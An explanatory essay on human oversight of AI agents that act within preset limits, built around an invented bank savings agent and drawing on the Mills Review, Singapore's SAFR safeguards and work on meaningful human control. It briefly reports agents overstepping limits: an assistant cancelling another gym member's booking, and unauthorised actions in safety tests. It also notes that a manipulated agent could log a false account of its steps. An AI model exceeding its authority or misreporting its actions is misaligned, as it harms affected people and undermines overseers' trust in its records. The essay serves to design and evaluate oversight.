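# Human oversight of AI that acts within agreed limits: control, consent, accountability and evidence

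## From approving each action to watching the results

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the ways people monitor an automated system, check what it produces, and stop or overrule it. In the familiar form, the software proposes a payment or a loan decision, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. This suits AI agents poorly. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other systems, and much of its value comes from the steps people no longer have to take. Some firms are therefore starting to set limits beforehand on what an agent may do, let it act continuously within them, and have people check the results later. People stay involved, but the change affects what they decide and what anyone can later prove about those decisions.

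In an invented example, a bank runs a savings agent that moves customers' money between accounts without asking them. For each customer, it can move up to £2,000 at a time and £5,000 a month, and only into accounts with deposit protection, which repays savers up to a limit if a bank fails. Every customer gets a weekly summary. The agent serves 10,000 customers and makes 40,000 moves a month, an average of four per customer.

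Two people might be said to oversee the agent. The customer has four moves a month to look at, while the bank employee assigned to supervise the agent (the overseer) has 40,000. Spending a minute on each of those 40,000 moves would take about 667 hours a month, more than four people's full-time work.

### One transfer, five roles

Engineers have graded automation by level for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea vehicles to the levels the car industry uses for automated driving. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) named their five levels after the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's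 involvement. Under this definition, autonomy is a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so the bank could use the same model and tools to build the savings agent at any of the five levels.

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), usually called the Mills Review, adapted the five roles to banking, insurance and investment. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, commissioned the report.

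Suppose a customer has £1,500 in an account that pays 1%, while a protected account elsewhere pays 4%. Moving the money would earn the customer an extra £45 over a year. Here is how that transfer works at each level.

| The customer's role | How the £1,500 moves | Who decides, and when | What trace remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | She has the agent explain the terms of both accounts, then makes the transfer herself | She does, as she makes the transfer | Her own payment instruction |
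| Collaborator | She and the agent compare accounts together and refine the choice | She does, in the course of the joint work | Her instruction and a record of the exchange |
| Consultant | The agent draws up a switching plan and asks for her preferences | She does, or the agent does on the strength of her answers | The plan and her answers |
| Approver | The agent prepares the transfer and waits | She does, just before the money moves | A dated yes to this sum and this account |
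| Observer | The agent makes the transfer overnight and lists it in the weekly summary | Nobody decides on this transfer; she agreed to the limits months ago | The limits, a log entry and a new balance |

The consultant row is vague because the Mills Review describes that level in two ways. In its summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in its diagram of the spectrum, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The diagram is closer to the definition in Feng and colleagues, where the consultant can comment and request changes but may be unable to take over the work. This difference affects whether a transfer can be traced to a decision by the customer. If she said only that she might need some money by summer, the agent turned a preference into a transfer, and her decision about that particular transfer is already missing two levels below the top of the spectrum.

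The meaning of "approver" also varies. In Feng and colleagues' version, the agent contacts the user only when it meets a failure it cannot get past, lacks a password, or reaches an action consequential enough to need her approval. She can list such actions beforehand, and a £1,500 transfer might not be among them. In Mills's example at the same level, the customer authorises each step of a savings switch. The same label therefore covers people who approve every step and people who are rarely asked. Feng and colleagues also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

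The two versions differ most at the top level. In Feng and colleagues' account, the observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch; she cannot give the agent new input or change its course. Mills's observer sets boundaries in advance, monitors outcomes and, inside a firm, intervenes when the system leaves its agreed parameters. Mills places a money-management agent that optimises balances while the customer monitors at this level, so the savings agent belongs here on that scale. But if the customer can lower her monthly limit, or tell the agent to leave one account alone, she has more control than Feng's observer, so the label "observer" is not enough to establish how much a firm's customers can do.

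### Before, during and after

Oversight varies not only in who decides but also in when a person can affect the outcome, and there are three possible timings. Under approval before action, a person must approve a particular action before it happens. Under live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can stop or redirect it. Under review after the fact, a person checks records or results afterwards. Mills offers firms nearly the same options, but the last is "review by exception", where people look only at cases that stand out. A person's role does not determine the timing. For example, an employee who watches the savings agent's transfers on a dashboard and a customer who reads about them on Sunday are both observers, but only the employee might catch a transfer before it happens.

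Most writing on the subject instead describes the human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds that "in the loop" mixes three traditions. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human makes corrections that help train the system. A user who clicks "approve" in an agent's window may be doing all three jobs at once.

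Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the clearest test of whether a person is in the loop or on the loop, which is to ask what would happen if she did nothing. If the process could not produce a decision without her, she is in the loop, and they compare her to a gate. If the process would finish anyway but she can prevent or change the result, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. Suppose the customer gets a message that £1,500 will move in an hour unless she objects. This feels much like a request for approval, but if she is asleep, the money moves, whereas a real request would have left it where it was. Baum and Laux point out that an influential scale of automation treats this difference as just one more step, from a computer that acts if the human approves to one that allows a limited time for a veto.

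On this test, approval before action is in the loop and live supervision is on the loop. Review after the fact also counts as on the loop, in a delayed form that can change how the agent behaves next month but not a transfer already made. Oversight is live if the person can step in before the action takes effect, however long that takes. If the bank held every transfer until an employee had checked the batch on Friday, that check would still come in time. Baum and Laux also recognise an advance form, in which someone sets the bounds before the system runs and revises them based on what it does. The savings agent combines the advance and delayed forms, with no oversight between them.

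*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would label this arrangement differently. It reserves "on the loop" for monitoring and stepping in on exceptions. In its terms, a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance is "over the loop", and can cope with volume but "sees individual harm late". The paper also argues that approving each action is inherently impossible when an agent plans and acts across a long task. That is plausible for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps an hour, but the savings agent's customers could manage four approvals a month. The bank drops the approvals because customers would rather not be asked, and because money earns only 1% while a request goes unanswered. It is fair to ask a firm why it has chosen to do without approval where approval is feasible.

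Part of the answer may be that a transfer can usually be undone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the person has only been notified and has exercised no control. A weekly summary gives the customer more control than that if they can send the money back. Mills expects retail finance to sort tasks by risk in a similar way, with more automation for routine, easily reversed actions and stronger controls for those that are high in value or material to the customer. The timing of oversight can then vary between one agent's actions. If the bank let the savings agent propose moves above £2,000 and required the customer to approve each one, the customer would be in the loop for those and on the loop for the rest. This is why Baum and Laux apply their labels to a particular decision process rather than a whole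 system.

### What each arrangement leaves behind

Suppose the £1,500 transfer turns out badly even though the agent broke none of its limits. The new account requires a week's notice for withdrawals, and the customer needed the money on Thursday for a deposit on a flat.

If she was approving each action, there is a record that she agreed to move this sum to this account at 9.14 on Tuesday. She may say that the notice period was in small print, and the bank may reply that it was on the screen, but they are arguing about a decision that a person made, at a known time, about the disputed transfer itself.

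If she was an observer, the record consists of a limit she accepted in the spring, a log entry and a balance. None of these is a judgement about this transfer by her or anyone at the bank, so anyone looking for one has to infer it. Perhaps she accepted notice accounts when she accepted the limits, or perhaps the overseer saw the transfer and thought it fine. But an overseer who studied the log and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never opened it, unless the bank has arranged for the difference to show. Baum and Laux make a related point about watchful non-intervention, where a supervisor pays attention and rightly does nothing. She has no causal effect on the outcome. Her value is that she would have stopped a bad one, which a log of ordinary operation doesn't show.

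This is the central difficulty with overseeing agents by their results, but it is easy to overstate if we assume approvals are better than they are. Baum and Laux's definition counts a sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver level. A dated approval proves that somebody decided, but it is poor evidence that she thought about it, since people often approve with little scrutiny. On some questions, the observer's records are better evidence. For example, a bank will learn far more about how its agent tends to behave from 40,000 logged transfers than from any single approval.

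Neither arrangement provides evidence by default of how well people carry out their oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for evaluators to measure whether overseers detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the situation recovers, instead of noting that an approval button exists. Mills reaches a similar position from the regulator's side. Firms cannot just say that a person remains in the loop; they will have to specify what that person is there to do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how cases are escalated to a human.

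### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills, one of the regulator's executive directors, to examine how advances in AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. According to the FCA's project web page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a call for views ran from 26 January to 24 February 2026 and the report came out on 6 July. Mills drew on 140 written submissions, meetings and roundtables, and a survey of more than 5,000 UK consumers.

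The Review makes seven recommendations to the FCA's Board and Executive, who decide whether to act on them. They include monitoring the move towards more autonomous systems and developing a framework for authorising and identifying agents and holding someone accountable for them. The law firm Freshfields reads the Review as proposing neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform. In the FCA's press release, its chair, Ashley Alder, defended the regulator's existing approach, which relies on broad principles and on outcomes for customers. The FCA went further in November with its own *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic AI products in financial services.

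Mills finds that, in general, existing regimes remain effective while AI assists people, but some come under strain as the human becomes an approver or an observer. The regime-by-regime table is less consistent, though two regimes fit this finding well: the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally answerable for parts of a firm, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Mills rates both as effective through the first three roles, more complex when the human is an approver, and under pressure when the human is an observer. In the observer role, a senior manager's control and a customer's consent both become harder to demonstrate.

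Problems appear sooner in three other areas. Rules on keeping services running through disruptions get harder to apply even at operator level, because so many firms depend on the same few AI providers. The perimeter around activities that need FCA authorisation starts to blur at collaborator level, and the boundary between regulated advice and general guidance at consultant level. These problems come from who supplies the AI and how far it shapes people's choices, so they would exist even if a human approved every transaction.

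All these ratings are forecasts about how rules will apply to systems that are still uncommon. Mills reports that early deployments in retail finance have mostly kept people as operators or collaborators, so there is no set of failed cases to examine, and much of the table describes what "may" or "is likely to" happen. Respondents wanted clarity about how to apply the existing regulatory system and did not seek to change it. They included financial firms and their trade bodies, which have obvious reasons to prefer guidance to new duties.

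The Mills Review expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous, and its spectrum is not a prediction that every use of AI will pass through all five roles. It thinks consumers will be mere observers only "in rare cases". Still, 20% of survey respondents said they would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within pre-set goals, which the FCA equates to 11 million adults. In the United States, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own agents to trade on criteria set beforehand. For the FCA's own supervisory work, the Review recommends taking AI up to the consultant and approver levels but not beyond them.

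## What the agreed limits are and what they leave open

When nobody approves individual transfers, the limits contain most of the decisions the customer and the bank have made. The savings agent has only three explicit limits: its two caps on value and the restriction to protected accounts. Large banks envisage more. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorganChase includes delegated authority, escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions and "least-privilege access", giving an agent only the access its task requires.

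A full set of limits has about eight parts. The savings agent's limits omit half of them and leave something open in the other half.

| Part | The savings agent's limit | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted actions | Move savings into protected accounts | Whether it may open or close accounts to do so |
| Tools and data | None | Whether it can read an account's charges, or see when the customer will need the money |
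| Value per action | £2,000 | What the move itself costs |
| Cumulative value | £5,000 a month per customer | The number of moves, and the total for all customers |
| Purpose | Implied: earn more interest | How much more, after what costs and over how long |
| Duration | None | Whether limits she accepted this spring still apply next spring |
| Escalation conditions | None | When the agent must stop and ask |
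| Withdrawal | None | How quickly a stop takes effect, and what happens to a transfer already under way |

A payment system can check a transfer against the £2,000 cap by looking at that transfer alone, but the monthly cap requires a running total. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to restrict agents, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history and a budget for each session so that it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. If the monthly total resets at the start of each calendar month, the savings agent can move £5,000 on 31 March and another £5,000 on 1 April. A rolling 30-day total would prevent this.

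Withdrawing permission becomes complicated when several people or agents share a chain of permissions. The same survey describes VERA, a scheme in which an agent that loses one authorisation keeps its access as long as another, independent one remains valid. This makes sense for an agent that serves many people. But if the two holders of a joint account had each authorised the savings agent, it could keep moving their money after one of them withdrew permission.

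### Access and authority

An agent can have technical access without authority, because the systems it connects to may let it do things that nobody entitled to decide has allowed. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking interface didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, though nobody had given it authority over other members' bookings. The man moved from fourth to third, and the agent could not undo the cancellation.

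The savings agent's £2,000 limit could fail in a similar way if it exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, because the bank is then relying on the model to follow that sentence every time. If the payment system rejects anything larger, the limit holds even when the agent misreads its instructions or an attacker takes control of it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes building whole applications this way, with a specification that sets out what the agents may do and surrounding software that enforces it without relying on the agents to comply.

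Safety tests give good reason not to depend on instructions alone. According to SC Media, Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 safety-evaluation runs. These were stress tests, so they don't measure how often agents would fail in ordinary banking.

Some limits are hard to enforce from outside, though. A payment system can easily compare a sum with £2,000, but it may lack the data to check that the customer's money will be protected, because that depends on how much of her protection she has already used at the receiving bank.

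The receiving bank can't easily tell whose agent is making a request or what the agent is allowed to do. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted access to bank accounts by outside agents, and that Singapore's regulator is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes how a service could check an agent's authority. The user creates a digital authorisation for a particular agent. The service the agent contacts then verifies that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the specific actions it is trying to take. South and colleagues compare this to how people already let an application read their calendar, though they think agents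 call for more care.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) summarises this approach as treating authority as scoped, auditable and revocable. For the savings agent, scoped authority would be a credential that carries the £2,000 and £5,000 caps. Auditable authority would let an investigator trace any transfer back to the permission behind it, and revocable authority would let the customer cancel that permission. Cryptography can also stop the agent from passing on more authority than it received, so the agent could let a second agent move £500 but not £3,000. These measures would establish that the customer allowed a transfer of that type, but not that the transfer is good for her.

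### A check before the money moves

The most detailed proposal for enforcing limits in finance is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), published in July 2026 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR is narrower than Singapore's general framework for agents and focuses on the moment between an agent's decision and its execution.

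The sequence below traces a £2,000 transfer by the savings agent. It follows *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. Details of the controls and records come from Boksic's *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (2026).

1. The agent declares the transfer in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope includes a list of the tools it called, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.
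2. The system matches the agent against its entry in a register of known agents. No other check begins until this one succeeds.
3. The system retrieves the controls that apply. They can come from the bank's policies, regulation, the rules of the product and the customer's own mandate. Some give exact answers, such as a limit on exposure. Others, such as a test of whether the evidence is good enough, often give only a probability.
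4. A "disposition engine" compares the transfer with those controls and picks one of four outcomes. The transfer goes ahead, goes ahead with a flag for monitoring, waits for a person, or fails.
5. An audit log records the decision. The system can add entries but not overwrite them, and any tampering leaves a trace.

Five factors guide the choice between outcomes: how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it looks. Each institution sets its own rules, so SAFR does not determine whether a £2,000 transfer must be escalated to a person. It is meant to improve how escalation works. Boksic quotes the white paper's criticism that escalation today is "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record.

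Oversight also has to stop an agent from changing an action after a person has approved it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance departments that do this by tying each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account. If the overseer approved a payment of £2,000 to one bank, the agent could not use that approval to send £1,900 to another.

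For each decision, the log records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time spent at each stage. An observer's arrangement leaves much less by default, only a log entry and the new balance. But if the transfer went ahead automatically, the log shows only that software compared it with the bank's rules. The log includes a person's judgement only if the system escalated the transfer.

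The agent's part of the record also needs checking. The white paper acknowledges that an attacker who manipulates the agent could make it produce a false but consistent account of its steps. Boksic argues that banks therefore need an independent record of traffic between the agent and other systems. He is writing for Treblle, which sells software that makes such records, but the argument is sound. How well a bank can keep an independent record depends partly on how it installs SAFR. Fintech News Singapore describes two options. In one, the agent writes a governance record before each action, and in the other, a gateway intercepts the agent's outgoing requests. A gateway can independently detect that £2,000 is about to leave an account, but the explanation for the payment would still come from the agent.

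SAFR has no legal force. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or a preview of either. MAS told Singapore's parliament in August that its general guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising, would cover agents. Companies have tried SAFR in payments, wealth management and work with clients, but the case studies come from firms involved in the project and don't show how often the checks catch a harmful action.

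### A £60 charge for £2 of interest

PYMNTS suggests that the greatest financial risk from agents will probably come from those that do exactly what they are allowed to do. The savings agent is an example of how this can happen.

Suppose a customer keeps £2,000 in an account that pays 4.0% and charges £60 for early withdrawal. The agent finds a protected account that pays 4.1% and moves the money overnight. The move costs her £60 and earns her about £2 more a year, so she would need 30 years to break even if both rates stayed the same.

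The agent stayed within every limit. It moved no more than £2,000, stayed below £5,000 for the month and chose a protected account. The caps restrict how much money moves, but her loss depends on the terms of the account the money came from, which none of the limits cover. If that account charges a flat £60 per withdrawal, four moves of £1,250 would also fit within the monthly cap and could cost her £240.

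SAFR might not stop the transfer, because the agent is on the register, the sum is within her mandate, and a £2,000 transfer doesn't look unusual. The engine would catch it only if someone had written a control for withdrawal charges or set the threshold for customer impact low enough to include £60. The log would still be useful afterwards. If the envelope lists two interest rates as evidence and the trace shows that the agent never looked up the old account's terms, the bank can see what went wrong and search for other customers with the same problem.

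Getting the £60 back would take a process outside the checkpoint, and few public descriptions of agent systems cover such processes. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, technical documents and other public sources. Forty clearly explained how agents' use of tools is controlled and 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only two clearly explained how to recover from a wrong action, and only one how an affected person could challenge such an action. The researchers chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so a more typical sample might contain fewer clear explanations. But they could count only what developers had made public, and some firms may have unpublished procedures.

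### £50 million a month

The second gap is that the bank has no cap on the total moved for all 10,000 customers. Each can have up to £5,000 moved in a month, so the limits together allow £50 million a month.

This could matter even if the agent works correctly. If a rival bank raises its rate to 4.5% on a Friday afternoon, the software is likely to make the same decision for many of its thousands of customers, because it reads the same rates for all of them. The limits don't spread transfers over the month, so the full £50 million could leave in one night. If the caps reset each calendar month, £100 million could leave in the two days around the end of a month.

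Losing £50 million in deposits would be a nuisance for a large bank, but for one with £500 million in deposits it would be a tenth of its funding. The Business Times warns that agents could rapidly move customers' deposits out of low-yield accounts, which would threaten a cheap source of funding for banks and could amplify a run in a crisis. This is a commentator's warning, and it does not cite a run that agents have caused. But the mechanism is simple enough that a bank can calculate its exposure before it launches an agent.

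A shared mistake would spread in the same way. If the agent overlooked the £60 charge for all 10,000 customers on the same night, together they would pay £600,000 to earn an extra £20,000 a year. Each customer would see a small loss in her weekly summary, with no sign that the others had lost money too.

No customer could have prevented this by choosing her limits more carefully, because her agreement covers only her own money. The bank has to cap the total, much as trading firms cap an algorithm's overall exposure. SAFR's exposure limits can include such a cap if the bank chooses to write one.

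The bank's cap would have drawbacks. If it allowed £10 million a month and the agent tried to move £50 million, £40 million would have to wait, and the bank would need a fair way to decide whose money to delay. The bank also profits from deposits that stay in accounts paying low interest, so a cap on money leaving could benefit the bank at its customers' expense. The cap wouldn't limit agents at other banks that respond to the same news.

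### Would tighter limits solve the problem?

Tighter limits have an advantage when the payment system enforces them, because the maximum then doesn't depend on how well the agent reasons. If the bank lowered the monthly cap to £1,000, the most that could leave in a month would fall from £50 million to £10 million, and an auditor could confirm this by multiplying the cap by the number of customers. However, the lower cap would restrict every customer every month to guard against a rare event, while a cap on the total would give the same protection on the few nights it was needed.

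Lowering the cap on each transfer might increase the £60 charge. If the bank cut the cap from £2,000 to £1,000, the agent could split the same transfer in two and incur the flat charge twice, so the customer would pay £120 for the same £2 of interest.

The bank could instead require a person's approval for any transfer above £1,000. Suppose a quarter of the 40,000 monthly transfers are that large. Spending ten minutes on each of those 10,000 cases would take an overseer about 1,667 hours a month, the full-time work of more than ten people. If the bank asked the customers instead, each would get one question a month on average. On the earlier £1,500 transfer, worth an extra £45 a year, each day of waiting would cost the customer about 12p, so she could wait sixteen months before losing as much as one £60 charge.

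Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval can also produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. They recommend checkpoints when an action is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the one who delegated it. The savings agent could ask the customer only when a move would trigger a charge. If that happened in 1% of moves, the bank would send 400 questions a month, or one for every 25 customers. This rule would catch the £60 case with far fewer questions than a lower cap would require, but only if someone had already thought of withdrawal charges.

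The agent's purpose is hard to write as a rule because the customer wants to be better off, but the system can only check things it can measure. Suppose the bank adds a rule that the extra interest in the first year must exceed any charge. The rule blocks the £60 case, but it also blocks a move that costs £60 and earns an extra £20 a year, which would pay off after three years and suit someone who won't touch the money for ten. If the bank extends the period to five years, the rule allows that move even for a customer who plans to buy a flat next spring and would lose money on it.

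The right period depends on her plans. The bank could ask when she will need the money, and a system could then check part of the purpose against her answer. But her plans may change without her telling the bank, and her answer wouldn't cover other circumstances. A rule about charges wouldn't help a customer who needed her money for a deposit but had to give a week's notice to withdraw it, or one who lost a mortgage discount because her savings balance fell. The bank can write a rule for each of these cases once somebody has thought of it, but often nobody does until a customer has been harmed.

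A 2026 IMF note on agents in payments helps explain why checks at the point of payment miss such cases. It distinguishes three stages: forming an intention, authorising and controlling the action, and settling the payment. It also contrasts agents' probabilistic decisions with the exact requirements of payment systems. An agent that misunderstands what the customer wants does so while forming the intention. The transfer then passes authorisation because, at that stage, it is an ordinary instruction to move £2,000.

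A bank could have a second AI model read the agent's reasons and assess whether each transfer serves the customer. SAFR leaves room for controls that give probabilities, and such a model might well flag a £60 charge that no rule covers. But unlike the £2,000 cap, it would sometimes be wrong, so the bank would have to choose how doubtful a transfer must look before it goes to a person. Lowering that threshold would let fewer bad transfers through but bring back the large number of escalations. The bank would also have to measure the model's error rate before it could say how much protection the check gives.

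## When a person who watches is still in control

The bank cannot anticipate every bad transfer when it sets limits, so it also relies on the overseer who watches the agent or checks its records. Whether she controls the agent depends on what control means. Mills warns that as AI becomes more autonomous, senior managers may struggle to exercise "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many states and scholars in that debate agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed account of what it required.

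Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to explain what meaningful human control requires. They point out that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for instance if her whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. They then adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is her own. They extend the theory from one person's mind to people and machines working together, and propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, that are both necessary for meaningful human control.

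### Does the agent respond to the right reasons?

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Good results don't prove that it does, so the test is what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures without error, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

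The savings agent may have the same weakness. It moves money to get a higher interest rate, even if the old account charges £60 for withdrawal or the customer needs the money on Thursday. Thousands of good transfers wouldn't reveal the problem, because a higher rate usually does make the customer better off.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people and screens around the software as part of the system, so the timing of oversight matters. If the customer must approve the transfer and sees the £60 charge, she can refuse, and the system then responds to her reason even though the agent doesn't. If someone supervises the agent live, the system responds only to what that person can see, which might include the charge but probably not the customer's plan to buy a flat. A review afterwards comes too late to prevent that transfer, though it can prevent later ones.

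A bank can also meet the tracking condition by simplifying the agent's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. The bank could let its agent use only accounts without withdrawal charges or notice periods. This would keep the agent from encountering charges without improving its ability to weigh them.

The condition does not specify whose reasons the system must respond to. They can be a designer's, a legislator's or a user's, and people may disagree about which are relevant. If the bank tuned the agent to favour accounts that paid the bank commission, the agent would respond well to the bank's reasons but badly to the customer's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot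 comply with the laws of war. A bank that claims its agent is under human control should therefore say whose reasons the agent responds to.

### Does anyone understand the agent and their own role?

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it may do and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when different people have the two kinds of understanding. For example, the programmers of a weapon know its weaknesses but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

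The same could happen at the bank. Its engineers may know that the agent compares only interest rates, but assume that the savings department has dealt with charges. The head of savings may accept responsibility for every transfer, but believe that the agent reads each account's terms. Tracing requires the same person to understand the agent and accept responsibility for what it does, so no one at the bank meets the condition.

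Requiring approval doesn't necessarily fix this. A customer who approves the agent's choice of account knows that she will live with the result, but she may not know how the agent made that choice. A live supervisor might meet the condition, but only if the bank has taught her how the agent fails. Even with review after the fact, the condition can hold if the head of savings understands the agent's weakness and knows that customers may rightly blame her for the charges.

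The bank's overseer can meet the condition without watching any transfer, because tracing can lead back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude from this idea that a pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that the systems' designers should make that check possible. The overseer should likewise find out, before she accepts the role, whether her screen shows withdrawal charges and how quickly she can stop a transfer.

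### What the overseer needs

Tracking and tracing concern the whole arrangement of people and software. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that she is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
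- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce risks, while giving proper weight to other interests such as those of users.

The table applies these conditions to one transfer. The customer gives the approvals, and the bank's overseer supervises the transfer live or reviews it later.

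| Condition | Approval before action | Live supervision | Review after the fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | Strong: without her yes, the money stays | Present only if she can stop the transfer in time | Absent, unless she can still reverse the transfer |
| Epistemic access | Good on her own plans; depends on the screen for charges | Weak: little time per transfer and little knowledge of the customer | Better on patterns, still weak on the customer's plans |
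| Self-control | Easy to keep up for four decisions a month | Hard to keep up through long, uneventful shifts | Easier, because she can set her own pace |
| Fitting intentions | Likely: it is her money | Depends on how the bank judges her work | Depends on how the bank judges her work |

Sterz and colleagues state that someone who only observes lacks causal power, as does someone with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. If the overseer's button halted only tomorrow's transfers, it would be a pseudo-option for the ones on her screen today. Lacking a real choice may also affect how overseers see their role. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a real choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

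Live supervision does best on causal power but can easily fail on self-control. The savings agent makes 40,000 moves a month, which is about 1,333 a day, or one every 65 seconds around the clock, and nearly all of them will be fine. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. They count such oversight as ineffective even if the person is willing and has a working stop button.

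The bank could have software select the transfers that need attention, such as those that trigger a charge. Sterz and colleagues expect such preselection to improve an overseer's knowledge, since she has fewer cases to study. But she would then depend on the software to select the right ones.

The way the bank organises her work can also undermine her good intentions. If she has to write a report each time she stops a transfer, she may let doubtful ones through. Sterz and colleagues warn that holding overseers to account carries this risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

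Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues add that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. But all four conditions are necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for the complete absence of another. For example, a rested, well-informed and honest reviewer can't reduce a risk if nothing she does can affect it.

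### Can anyone control a transfer that has already happened?

This suggests a general argument against relying on later review:

1. To control an action, a person must be able to change its outcome.
2. Nobody can change an action that has already happened.
3. Review after the fact takes place once the action has happened.
4. Therefore, review after the fact is not control of that action.

The argument has a gap, because premise 1 is about an action's outcome and premise 2 is about the action itself. Nobody can change the fact that Tuesday's transfer took place, but on Sunday somebody may still be able to undo its effects.

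Suppose the agent mistakenly moves £2,000 from an account that pays 4% to one that pays 1%, with no charges or notice period at either bank. If the overseer finds the mistake a week later and sends the money back, the customer loses about £1.15 in interest. The review came after the transfer, but the bank still had almost complete control over the outcome.

Returning the £2,000 to the old account does not return the £60 withdrawal charge. The bank can refund the charge, but that compensates the customer for a loss the review failed to prevent. If she needed the £2,000 on Thursday for a deposit on a flat, the seller may have found another buyer before a review on Sunday, and it may then be too late to compensate her properly. Mills notes that at high levels of autonomy, harm may occur before consumers are aware of it.

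Shi and DiFranzo give a similar example from software. An agent's changes to a code repository can be easy to roll back, while a message it sent during the same task remains public. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on which effect matters and when somebody tries to reverse it. Premise 2 would be accurate if it said that nobody can change an outcome after the last moment when reversal would help. The conclusion would then apply only to reviews after that moment.

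Outsiders often can't tell whether a check comes in time. Only 6 of the 63 public sources that Shi and DiFranzo examined made clear where the checkpoints were.

Review can still help control later transfers. If the overseer discovers the £60 charge, for instance, the bank can add a rule against such transfers, although this won't help the customer who has already paid. Sterz and colleagues count adding such a rule as oversight because their definition includes adjusting a system's parameters and reversing faulty decisions, as well as stepping in while it runs. Langer and colleagues define oversight more narrowly, as monitoring and intervening "typically at runtime".

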